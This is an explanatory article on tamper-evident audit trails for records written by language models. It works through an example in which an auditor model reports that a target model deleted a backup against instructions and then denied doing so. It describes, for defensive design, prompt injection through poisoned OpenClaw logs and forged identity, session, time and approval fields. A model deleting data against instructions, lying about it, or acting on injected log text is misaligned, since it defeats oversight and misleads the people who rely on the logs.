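# Runtime-stamped provenance and tamper-resistant audit trails for records written by language models

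## What an audit record contains and who can write to it

An audit log is a record of events in a system that lets someone who was not present establish later what happened. Companies now run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents that work through long tasks by calling tools such as a web search, a file editor or a database. The models write much of the log of each run. They also write findings about other models when a laboratory uses one to test another.

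*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions, whose entries have a time and a place in a sequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a broader aim, that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. How to achieve this is less settled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026).

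A language model by itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude outputs a structured request, a program runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That program is the runtime, which many papers call the harness. The recorder is the component that writes the audit log, and it may sit inside or outside the runtime.

Suppose a testing firm checks whether a developer's model, the target, follows instructions when it manages files. The firm has a second model, the auditor, play an employee and talk with the target for about twenty turns. The auditor concludes that the target deleted a backup it was told to keep, then denied deleting it. The auditor calls a tool named record_finding with a sentence about the event, a severity score and the numbers of two messages, and the recorder saves an entry. Six weeks later, an engineer at the developer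 disputes the finding.

This arrangement is ordinary. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an open-source tool in which an auditor model converses with a target for up to 30 turns by default. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list, with a written justification that cites messages. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The example differs from Petri in that the auditor writes the verdicts, through record_finding, instead of a judge.

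### Content fields and provenance fields

The engineer opens the disputed entry and finds eight fields.

| Field | Value in the entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The target deleted the March backup against instructions and then denied it | Content |
| Severity | 7 of 10 | Content |
| Messages relied on | 14 and 17 | Content |
| Author | The auditor, with its model version | Provenance |
| Target | The target's model version | Provenance |
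| Session | 4471 | Provenance |
| Time | 19 August 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Provenance |
| Tool call number | 38 | Provenance |

Content fields hold what somebody found or did, and the auditor has to write them because the judgement is its own. Provenance fields hold where the record came from, which the runtime can record more reliably than the auditor. The NIST control AU-3, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. It does not specify which party supplies each item. That choice matters a lot when the auditor is a language model, because the model would be guessing at a date that the runtime can read from a clock.

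*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, draws a similar line between evidence and execution. An item counts as evidence if it carries content that a reader can compare with other content, and as execution if it is an event with an actor and a time interval, identified by the fact that it happened. A flat log puts both in one line, which is why the entry above looks like one statement by one writer. The survey also sorts recorded relations by whether the runtime emitted them, a model or a person inferred them later, or the agent declared them about itself. It rates declarations as the weakest. Under that scheme, the tool call number is the runtime's own output, the finding is an inference about the target, and an author name typed by the auditor would be a declaration.

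In practice, content fields and provenance fields arrive in separate places. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has a message identifier and a model name at the top level. The tool call below them has its own identifier, and all the arguments the model wrote are in a single object named "input". A developer can therefore take the content fields from that object and fill the provenance fields from the runtime's own state, which is runtime stamping. If the auditor supplies a session number anyway, the recorder should keep it only as a claimed value, labeled as unverified.

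The list of messages is a borderline case. The auditor chooses them, so the field is content, but the runtime can check that messages 14 and 17 exist in session 4471, though not that they support the finding. The list also preserves the link to sources that a summary often loses. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how summarising collapses many sourced episodes into one unsourced statement. A finding that reduces twenty turns to one sentence does the same unless it keeps its references.

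### Who can supply or alter a field

Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* lists tools that let an auditor set the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and register tools that consist of only a name, a description and parameters. By default, the auditor makes up the results when the target calls these registered tools. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier message, which removes everything after that message from the target's context, while the auditor retains it. So the auditor may have made up the March backup, and the target may have refused to delete it in two earlier branches that the auditor discarded.

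The auditor receives the schema of record_finding and whatever the tool returns, but not the implementation. It can put any text into the arguments, since a strict schema constrains only their shape. Whether it can also change the stored log depends on its other tools. Petri writes its logs to a local directory by default, so if an operator gave the auditor a command line with write access to that directory, the auditor could alter the log.

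The target has the narrowest view. It sees only its system prompt, the messages and the tool results, in the form that a human user and working tools would give them. It can alter only its own replies, but the auditor reads those replies and can copy a string that looks like a session number or a date into its own arguments.

The runtime handles everything that passes between the models and the client-side tools, and it also has the clock, the session identifier and the count of calls. This gives it direct access to most provenance values, but also lets it falsify them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the runtime itself writes it. The other thirteen did not keep even that. The verdicts came from a language model,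 which had to quote the file and line for each one. A model from a second vendor also found no independently checkable record, though it gave one framework partial credit.

Tools and outside services have information only about their own part of the exchange, but they may have more information about that part than the runtime does. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. Several of these calls can finish before the runtime receives any response, and the runtime then logs what Anthropic returned. The runtime also relies on the provider to report which model version answered, because the runtime has a record only of the model it requested. A time-stamping service has the least information. It receives a fingerprint of a document, adds the time and signs the two together, without access to the document's contents.

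The operator is the organisation that runs the runtime, which in the example is the testing firm. It owns the machine and the storage, and its staff can change the recorder's code before a run and the log file afterwards. They usually control the keys too, but they cannot alter copies already sent outside the organisation. When a company audits its own models, it is both operator and developer, so an outsider who doubts the log has no second organisation to ask.

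### Authorship, integrity, completeness and truth

The engineer could dispute the record's authorship, integrity, completeness or truth. She would dispute authorship by saying that the entry does not come from the auditor, or comes from a session with an older version of the target. Integrity means that no stored entry has changed since the recorder wrote it, and she would dispute it by saying that the auditor filed a severity of 3 and somebody later raised it to 7. Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one, and she would dispute it by saying that the log omits the two branches in which the target refused. She could also accept the entry as authentic, unaltered and part of a full log, but dispute its truth by maintaining that the target never denied anything.

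A record can pass an integrity check and still be incomplete or false, as Dai and colleagues showed by experiment. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, so that each entry contained a fingerprint of the one before. They then made aider write the record incorrectly while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

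Records can also have gaps without any interference, even when everything in them is true. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three in one reply, the runtime rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the released version with GPT-5.5 and found that 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls the model had made, though all 19 looked complete. The researchers noticed the missing calls only because they had kept a separate record outside the runtime.

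Proof of a record's integrity also does not establish who wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes depositing fingerprints of agent records on a blockchain. It claims only that this method can show that an artifact existed in a given form by a given time, and that any later change can be detected. Other controls must establish who produced the artifact and whether they had permission.

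Truth is the hardest of the four to check automatically. In the scheme of *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a program can check the provenance of a stored memory without calling a model, but it can check the memory's truth only where a test can settle the matter. Where no such test exists, the paper marks the check as open. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, gives an example of such a test. An agent that claims its software passes the tests must name a saved version of the code. The executor, a component outside the agent's control, copies that version into a fresh directory that the agent cannot write to, runs the tests and records which version it ran. Fingerprinting the agent's working directory would be weaker, because a configuration file that version control ignores can change the test result without changing the fingerprint.

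If the backup was a real file, the runtime could help settle part of the disputed finding by recording whether the file still existed after message 14. Someone would still have to read the target's words in message 17 and judge whether they amount to a denial.

### Debugging traces, audit logs and two kinds of protection

Most agent software already produces a trace, a record of steps and timings that helps developers find faults. A tracing library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, holds up to 2,048 spans (timed steps) in a queue by default and drops further spans when the queue is full. Developers can change this with the BlockOnQueueFull option. The default makes sense for debugging, where losing some entries is acceptable and nobody wants a slow logging service to stall a product. With an audit log, the program needs to wait, stop, or at least record that it lost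 something. If the span for tool call 38 is missing, the testing firm can't defend its finding.

The readers also differ. A developer who reads her own trace has no reason to suspect the writer, but the engineer in the example reads a log that another firm produced. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evidence or signing for traces in the published descriptions of observability and provenance systems, so a reader can trust such a trace only as much as whoever holds it. Their survey is curated, and they warn that a system with these protections could exist without appearing in their tables.

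Protection against later changes takes two forms, which the literature tends to conflate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), for example, groups append-only storage, hash-chained records and anchoring to an outside ledger under "tamper-resistant" logging. A log is tamper-resistant if access rules, storage or hardware make it hard to change later, and tamper-evident if someone can detect a change after the fact. NIST's term "tamper-proof" is a stronger claim than either. A database that refuses all updates is tamper-resistant, but an administrator who bypasses this restriction may leave no trace. A signed file on a shared laptop is hardly tamper-resistant, since anyone can overwrite it, but it is tamper-evident because the next person to check the signature will detect the change.

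### Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures

Tamper-evidence rests on three cryptographic tools, which differ in who needs a secret.

A cryptographic hash turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length:

h = H(m)

Here m is the entry, H is a public function and h is the resulting hash. Changing the severity from 3 to 7 gives a completely different h, and if H is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. But H uses no secret, so if the log stores each entry beside its hash, anyone who can edit the file can change the severity, compute the new hash and leave a matching pair. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controls for agent runs, notes that an adversary who can rewrite a whole hash-chained file can recompute every link, and the result verifies. Such an adversary cannot change a hash that somebody has already copied to a place the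 adversary doesn't control.

A message authentication code adds one secret key, k, which the writer and the checker share:

t = MAC(k, m)

The recorder stores the tag t with the entry, and a checker who also has the key k recomputes the tag and compares the two. Without k, neither an intruder who edits the file nor the auditor can produce a valid tag. This works well when one organisation both writes and checks the entries, but badly in a dispute between two organisations, because the key that checks a tag can also make one. If the testing firm gives k to the engineer, either side could have produced the entry, and an arbitrator cannot tell which did.

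A digital signature splits the key in two, a private key sk that signs and a public key pk that checks:

s = Sign(sk, m), and Verify(pk, m, s) gives true or false

The firm can publish pk, which lets the engineer, an arbitrator or anyone else check the entry but not forge one. A valid signature ties the entry to whoever controls sk, which in the example is the recorder and, behind it, the testing firm. The auditor is a language model and holds no key, so the entry's link to it depends on the recorder having filled in the author field correctly before signing. The signature is valid even if the recorder signs a false entry.

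## Why a model cannot vouch for its own identity, session or time

Suppose that nobody in the testing firm's case has any reason to cheat or has planted text for the auditor to read, and that record_finding has three extra arguments, for the author, the session and the time. The auditor will fill them in because the schema requires it to. The values will look right, but they can't be relied on because they come from the auditor itself.

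A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes how likely each possible token is from two inputs: its weights, which are the numbers that training fixed, and its context, which is the text in front of it. In symbols, the value v that ends up in a field is a draw from

p(v | c, θ)

where c is the context and θ the weights. Neither input contains a clock. If the firm runs the same context through the same weights today and again in January, the probabilities are the same, although the correct time is not. The auditor can therefore get the time right only if somebody put it in the context, or by luck.

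### How a model fills in a date

The entry in the example needs the timestamp 19 August 2026, 14:02:11 UTC. After the auditor writes the name of the time field, the most likely continuation is a date, because dates follow such names in the training text. The auditor bases the year, month and day on the dates common in that text and on any dates in the conversation. Neither source favours 11 over 43 for the seconds, so it writes a plausible number. The finished timestamp has the correct format, and a reader can't tell which digits had a basis.

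van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year comes out when a model has no date to copy. They used two tasks. The associative task gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looks at the tense of the next verb. The model's current year is the first year for which a present or future verb is likelier than a past one. Across 13 base models, which have learned only to continue text, this year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data.

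In the declarative task, researchers asked models for the current year directly, in ten wordings. Before instruction training, the answers of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction training, it consistently answered 2023, the year its data ended and the most common year in the instruction data. When the researchers repeated the instruction training with every number from 1000 to 9999 raised by 200, the model answered 2223.

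A model can thus give consistent answers about the date without having access to it. It states roughly the year its training data ended, and companies use models for months or years after that. Most of these experiments used small open models, but larger models also have no clock among their inputs.

### Time that passes during a session

An auditor that saw the correct time at the start of a session lacks the information to work out how much time has passed since then. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model computes only while it processes input and generates text, and does nothing while it waits. It can observe how many tokens a user sent, but the user may have typed them slowly or pasted them in a second. In theory, a model could estimate how long its own output took from the number of tokens, if it had a figure for its generation speed.

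How fast a model generates text depends on the machine. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's interface and 20 seconds on a consumer's graphics card. The prompt contains none of this information. He gave 68 tasks to four models and asked each model afterwards how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B came close on average, with 30 seconds against 27, but Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence because its estimates did not correlate with the actual durations. In a smaller test of six longer tasks involving tools, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds" for work that had run for 10 minutes.

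Timestamps in the context help less than one might expect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ended with a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and had at least five people judge whether each version needed a new call. They kept the 3,016 samples on which people clearly preferred one option.

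The score is the average of two success rates, one for samples where people wanted a new tool call and one for samples where they did not, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%, and most models called tools more often, even when people saw no need. A search of the reasoning that Qwen3 models write before they answer found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

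This experiment tested decisions about tools, and a model that ignores a timestamp when making a decision might still copy it correctly into a field. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues greatly raised the scores of several small open models with targeted training, but such training teaches a model to use a time it receives, and somebody still has to supply that time.

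### Names and versions

A model's name is a label its developer attaches to a set of weights. The model will produce that name only if it learned to from its training text, which usually mentions many other models.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity. Seven of them (26%) confused themselves with another model or named the wrong creator. One wrong answer was enough to count a model as confused, so the figure doesn't measure how often each model errs. The study assumed that the developers were honest. The confused models' word patterns differed enough from each other that the researchers blamed hallucination (plausible but false text) rather than secret reuse of another company's model. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that had earlier appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, passed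 every question with the same fixed introduction, so developers can evidently train a model to give the right answer.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 recent models with 12 prompts, holding ten conversations per prompt. Models that cannot read images received only nine of the prompts. An AI judge compared each model's claims with the facts. Models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate. Its rate rose to 96% when hedged and role-played claims were included. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed near zero.

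Most of those prompts try to trick the model with riddles, puzzles or invented scenes, so the overall rates overstate the problem for logs where nobody is trying to trick it. One prompt comes close to an ordinary question. A user who pays for several models asks which one this is, to find the right subscription website. Excluding MiniMax-M2.7, for which the paper's figures conflict, 8 of 15 models gave a wrong identity at least once in ten conversations, and Seed-2.0-Lite and MiMo-v2.5 did so in all ten. Krishna and Jain had no human labels, and when they checked some verdicts by hand, they found the judge inconsistent at separating direct from hedged claims.

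Results also change between versions, so a firm that tests one version learns little about the next. The rate of direct false claims fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

An audit also needs to identify the model's version as well as its company, because the engineer's dispute may depend on the version. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, questioned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API without a system prompt. When asked which model it was, GPT-4o typically answered that it was based on GPT-4, but sometimes answered GPT-3.5. When asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. That question is leading, but a runtime's instructions can mislead a model in the same way if they mention a model by name. Gemini 2.0 Flash typically named Google as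 its developer but never gave its own model name. Newer reasoning models did better.

The auditor can't work out the target's identity from its replies either. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models read a text and had to name the model that wrote it. Even with a list of the ten candidates, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

Text contains evidence of which model wrote it, which an outside observer can measure. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model by counting its one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color" and comparing them with the answers of known models. With forty answers, the method identified the right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases. It also matched 92 of 96 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) to the model the provider named. The comparison needs samples from many models, which a model filling in an author field does not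 have. *Forty Questions* also notes that a provider can compress the weights, add a default system prompt or change the reasoning setting without changing the model's name. Any of these can alter the answers, so even a correct name may describe only part of what ran.

### Session numbers and call numbers

Training can make a model likely to give the right name, but not the right session number. A provider uses the same unchanged weights for many conversations at once. The firm's runtime created the number 4471 when the session began and stored it with the messages. If sessions 4471 and 4472 begin with identical text, the formula above gives identical probabilities for both, so the auditor has no basis for writing a different number in each.

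The auditor can't reliably work out the tool call number by counting the calls in its context, because that count can differ from the runtime's. The runtime may have shortened a long conversation, or rejected a reply without keeping it, as SWE-agent does. It may also number calls across branches that the auditor rolled back, and the auditor would need to follow the same rule. Language models are also weak at counting. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) cites work that links failures in counting and copying to the way early tokens lose influence in a long text.

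### Putting the right values in the prompt

The runtime can address these problems by writing the correct date, name and session number into the prompt. Chat products already do something similar. Lehr and colleagues got GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to reveal the openings of their system prompts on the web, and all three contained a name and the current date. In that setting, GPT-4o consistently corrected users who called it Claude or Gemini. This approach often works, and a model that needs to judge whether a document is out of date should receive the date.

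Having a model copy the date from its prompt is a less convincing way to fill in an audit record. van Adrichem and colleagues put a year into the system prompt and asked for the current year, for 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B gave exactly that year in 50.7% of cases, and a version trained on such prompts did so in 94.6%. Qwen3.5 scored 100% at three sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 scored 98.6% at 12 billion parameters and only 29.6% at 27 billion. The scoring is strict because it averages the answers to several wordings, so a few stray answers can spoil a match. Many of the target years are also implausible as the current year, and a capable model would probably copy today's date correctly nearly every time.

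Nearly every time is still a poor standard for a log. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* notes that the usual training and decoding methods do not guarantee exact reproduction, and that models often split a number into several tokens, which makes small changes easy to introduce. The paper deals with long stretches of data, and a date is much shorter, though a session identifier can be a long string of random characters. Suppose that the value in the prompt is correct with probability s and that the model miscopies it with probability e. Ignoring lucky mistakes, the entry is correct with probability

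s(1 − e)

which can never exceed s. If e were one in a thousand, a log of 10,000 entries with three copied fields each would contain about 30 wrong values, and nothing in the log would show which ones.

The model may also rely on other information in the context instead of the value in the prompt. The auditor has read about a March backup, and the conversation may contain file dates, version numbers and the target's remarks about what day it is. Training can interfere too. In the experiment with 351 target years, the specially trained model gave the stated year when asked for it, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases and never implied a year outside 2019 to 2030. A date in the prompt can also become outdated. If the runtime writes it only once, at the start of a nine-hour session, a model that copies it exactly at the end will be nine hours off.

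The model also cannot correct a source that is wrong. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system prompt that it was ChatGPT, then had it match words such as "me" and "they" with either GPT or Gemini. It answered consistently with being GPT for 98% of the words. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure dropped to 6%. Each condition had 240 separate queries. In the testing firm, if somebody moved the auditor to a new version and forgot to update the name in its prompt, the auditor would sign every finding with the old version's name. Someone could also use this weakness to put a false name in the log deliberately.

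A recorder that has the runtime's values can write them into the entry directly, so the firm gains nothing by having it check the model's copies against them. Every provenance value in the example already exists somewhere outside the auditor.

| Provenance field | What the auditor would need in order to fill it in | Where the value exists |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Which role the runtime assigned to this call | The runtime, which made the call |
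| Author's model version | Which weights the provider loaded, and their current name | The provider; the runtime has the name it requested and the name the provider returned |
| Target's model version | Which model produced the replies it is reading | The target's provider; the runtime has the requested and returned names |
| Session | An identifier created outside the model | The runtime's session store |
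| Time | A clock reading at the moment of the call | The clock of the machine that runs the runtime |
| Tool call number | Every earlier call, including rejected and rolled-back ones, and the numbering rule | The runtime's counter |

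## How false provenance enters a record and what it does to an audit

A model can get a name or a date wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead it. It can also copy a wrong value from text it has read, and whoever wrote that text may have put the value there to get it into the log. The testing firm's auditor reads all of the target's replies, so any of them could be the source of such a value.

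### Labels in the same text as content

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The provider's software marks each message in that sequence with a role tag, which shows whether the text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. Users and web pages normally can't write these tags, but they can write ordinary text that claims to come from someone else, and the model receives that claim in the same sequence as the genuine tags.

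Models do not reliably give the genuine tags priority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed the same passages of web text inside each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's. The style of the text mattered much more than the tag. This is one conversation in one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They measured internal activity and behaviour under attack,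 not how models fill in log fields, but an auditor with the same weakness could easily attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker.

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database doesn't run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to ignore instructions in data, or marking the data for it, makes mistakes rarer, but David C doubts that either will ever remove the problem. He recommends putting safeguards in ordinary software around the model.

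The software around a language model can also introduce false provenance. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compared nine coding agents and found that those that kept the speaker in a separate field preserved who had said what, while those that wrote the speaker's role into the text did not.

### How one finding becomes two log entries

Suppose the testing firm keeps its log as a plain text file with one entry per line, each starting with a time, an author and a session number. The auditor asks the target what happened to the March backup. The target's answer includes a line in the same format, with a human reviewer's name and a message that the backup is safe and the case closed. The target may not have meant to deceive anyone. It works with files and may have read a similar log.

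The auditor quotes the answer in its finding, as a careful auditor would. The recorder writes the finding to the file unchanged, including the line break before the imitation entry. The log now seems to hold two entries, the auditor's finding and a human reviewer's decision to dismiss it. A program that counts entries by line will also count two. Nobody has changed the file since the recorder wrote it, so a fingerprint taken then will still match.

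Structured encoding prevents the split. In JSON, a common format for structured data, each text value has a name and is enclosed in quotation marks. The encoder replaces any line breaks and quotation marks inside the value with codes. A program that reads the file turns these codes back into the original characters, so the target's whole answer stays inside the finding. This works only if the recorder uses a proper encoder. If a developer builds the JSON by joining pieces of text, a quotation mark in the target's answer can still end the field early.

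Encoding cannot prevent a false author if record_finding lets the auditor fill in that field. The auditor may copy the human reviewer's name from the target's answer into the author field, and the entry will still be valid JSON. Checking the name against a staff list may not catch the error either, since the reviewer may work at the firm. Likewise, session numbers 4471 and 4472 are both well formed, so a format check would not catch one entered in place of the other.

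| What happens | Plain-text log | Structured log |
|---|---|---|
| The finding contains a line that looks like an entry | Seems to hold two entries | Holds one entry, with the line inside the finding |
| The auditor puts a name from the target's answer in the author field | Names the wrong author | Names the wrong author |

### Log forging in the security catalogue

Engineers have known about the splitting problem for at least twenty years. In 2006, MITRE, an American non-profit, added log forging to the Common Weakness Enumeration, its catalogue of typical software faults. The entry is now *CWE-117*, "Improper Output Neutralization for Logs". The fault occurs when a program builds a log message from outside input without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in the log file. MITRE still uses "log forging" for attacks that add entries or change how software parses an existing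 one.

MITRE gives the example of a web application that expects a number and logs any input it can't read as one. If someone sends a word followed by a line break and a second message, the log shows two entries, and the second falsely reports that a user has logged out. MITRE also lists a case involving false entries with false timestamps. It says attackers can use such entries to cover their tracks, for instance by skewing statistics, or to implicate someone else. They can also corrupt the file's format so that automatic tools can't process it.

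The remedies are input validation and output encoding. A program should accept only input that fits a strict description of what it expects, since a list of forbidden strings will probably miss something. It should also encode its output so that the program reading it handles it in the same way. Both work well for a number or a date. But a finding is free text, and the target's exact words may be the evidence, so the firm has to encode the text rather than reject everything unusual in it.

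The fault still turns up in new software. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* lists 241 vulnerabilities, although some concern a different problem, logs that exposed passwords or other private data. Until 2026, the web crawler Crawl4AI copied web addresses and error messages supplied by users into its log lines, where a line break could start a false entry. Its developers added a filter that removes line breaks and control characters from every record. A July 2026 advisory for netfoil, which logged domain names without checking their characters, gives the impact as "Depends on how the logs were used."

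### OpenClaw and logs that a model reads

A February 2026 advisory on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built on language models, also mainly concerned how people used the logs. CIRCL's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) reproduces the advisory. A program connecting to OpenClaw sends headers, which are short pieces of text about the request. The Origin header gives the site the request came from, and User-Agent names the program that sent it, but the program can put anything in either header. If a connection closed before it was complete, OpenClaw copied these headers into its log without neutralising special characters or limiting the length. A stranger who could reach the server could therefore write to its log without a password.

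In a traditional log, this would be ordinary log forging. But OpenClaw's users also ask the assistant to troubleshoot its own installation, which it does by reading its own logs. A stranger's text could then enter the model's context alongside operating data that seems reliable, and the model might follow instructions in that text.

*Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (Eye Security, 2026) describes the security company's tests of a flaw it had found. The headers could hold almost 14,800 characters, and internet scans found more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach. The researchers placed text in the log that imitated a separate log record, then asked their own agent to debug the system. The agent noticed the text, warned of a possible attack and did not act on it. Eye Security could not reliably get any other result. It suggested that a more patient attacker might, which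 a test of one installation can neither confirm nor rule out.

GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.1 out of 10, because an attack is difficult, needs some action by a user and causes limited damage. CIRCL adds that the impact is limited for anyone who does not feed the logs to a model or other automation. That rating seems fair for a personal assistant whose logs mainly help with debugging. It would be too low for an audit log, because an entry that a stranger could have written is a problem even if no model acts on it.

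Version 2026.2.13 removes control and formatting characters from the headers and shortens them before logging. For users who could not update, the advisory recommended treating logs as untrusted input in AI-assisted debugging and restricting who could reach the server. Treating logs as untrusted also makes sense after the update, since a short header can still contain a false statement in plain words.

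### What a false value does in each field

The harm from a false value depends on the field. The table shows what could go wrong in the dispute about the March backup. The example's record has no field for approvals, but the record of an agent that must ask before it deletes a file needs one.

| Field | False value | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The entry for the deletion names the auditor instead of the target | The blame moves to the auditor |
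| Time | The deletion appears ten minutes early, before the instruction to keep the backup | The target seems to have broken no instruction |
| Session | The finding carries the number 4472 instead of 4471 | One case loses its evidence, and another gains a deletion that never happened there |
| Approval | An entry shows that the employee agreed to the deletion | The target seems to have had consent |

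Other OpenClaw advisories from 2026 show that such values get into real systems. The clearest case of false identity is in CIRCL's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026). One session of the assistant could send messages to another, and OpenClaw stored them under the role "user" without recording where they came from. Anyone who read the transcript later would have concluded that a person had given the instruction. The corrected version keeps the old role, because model providers expect it, but adds a separate provenance field that records the source. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) reported that in some installations, a program on the same machine could supply identity headers that only a trusted intermediary should have been able to set.

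A false time can also provide an alibi. If the file disappeared at 14:01 and an entry places an agent in a different session at that minute, an investigator will probably look elsewhere. A change of a few seconds can be enough to reverse the apparent order of two events.

GitLab's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* (2026) describes a flaw in the session field. OpenClaw accepted a session key supplied from outside, so a caller with a valid access token could send messages into a session of its choice. Checking the token would not have exposed this, because the caller did have permission to connect. The flaw scored 7.1 (high), and CIRCL's page on the messages stored as "user" also gives a high rating. Both flaws rank far above the unfiltered headers because they let a sender influence what an agent does. They are also worse for an auditor, because false values in the proper fields look more convincing than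 stray text in a log line.

A party that needs permission may supply the approval itself. In GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026), OpenClaw accepted the permissions that a connecting program declared for itself before the server had approved them. False consent can also enter a record without anyone forging it. Summarising a long conversation can remove the labels showing who said what, so an assistant's suggestion can be recorded as the user's decision. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 of 49 combinations of memory instructions and model stored some claims with more authority than their source allowed, on average in 18% of test cases.

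### How possible forgery weakens honest entries

Even a genuine entry recording a finding against the target is weaker evidence if the engineer knows that text from the target could have reached the author field.

An entry supports the claim that an event happened if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely:

L = P(entry | event) / P(entry | no event)

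In an invented example, an auditor files a finding with probability 0.99 if the target deleted the backup and denied it, and with probability 0.001 if the target did not. The entry then multiplies the odds that the event happened by 0.99 / 0.001, or 990.

Let f be the probability that somebody would have forged the entry if the auditor had not filed it. With a for 0.99 and b for 0.001, the ratio becomes

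L = (a + (1 − a)f) / (b + (1 − b)f)

If f is 0.2, the top is 0.992 and the bottom is about 0.201, so the entry favours the event by only about 5 to 1. Forgery hardly changes the top, because the auditor would nearly always have filed a true finding anyway. It raises the bottom two-hundredfold, because almost every entry about an event that never happened would come from a forger.

Suppose the engineer thought, before opening the log, that there was a 1% chance of the deletion and denial. Her prior odds are then 1 to 99, and multiplying them by L gives her new odds.

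| Probability of forgery, f | Weight of the entry, L | Her belief after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 495 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 90 to 1 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 5 to 1 | 5% |

A 1 in 100 chance of forgery removes about nine tenths of the weight. This chance, f, varies between entries in the same log because it depends on whether anyone has a reason to forge them. More people might have a motive to invent a serious finding about a competitor's model than a routine file read. The loss is therefore greatest for the entries that people are most likely to dispute. It also affects entries in the target's favour, so a developer whose model behaved well can't rely on the log to show that.

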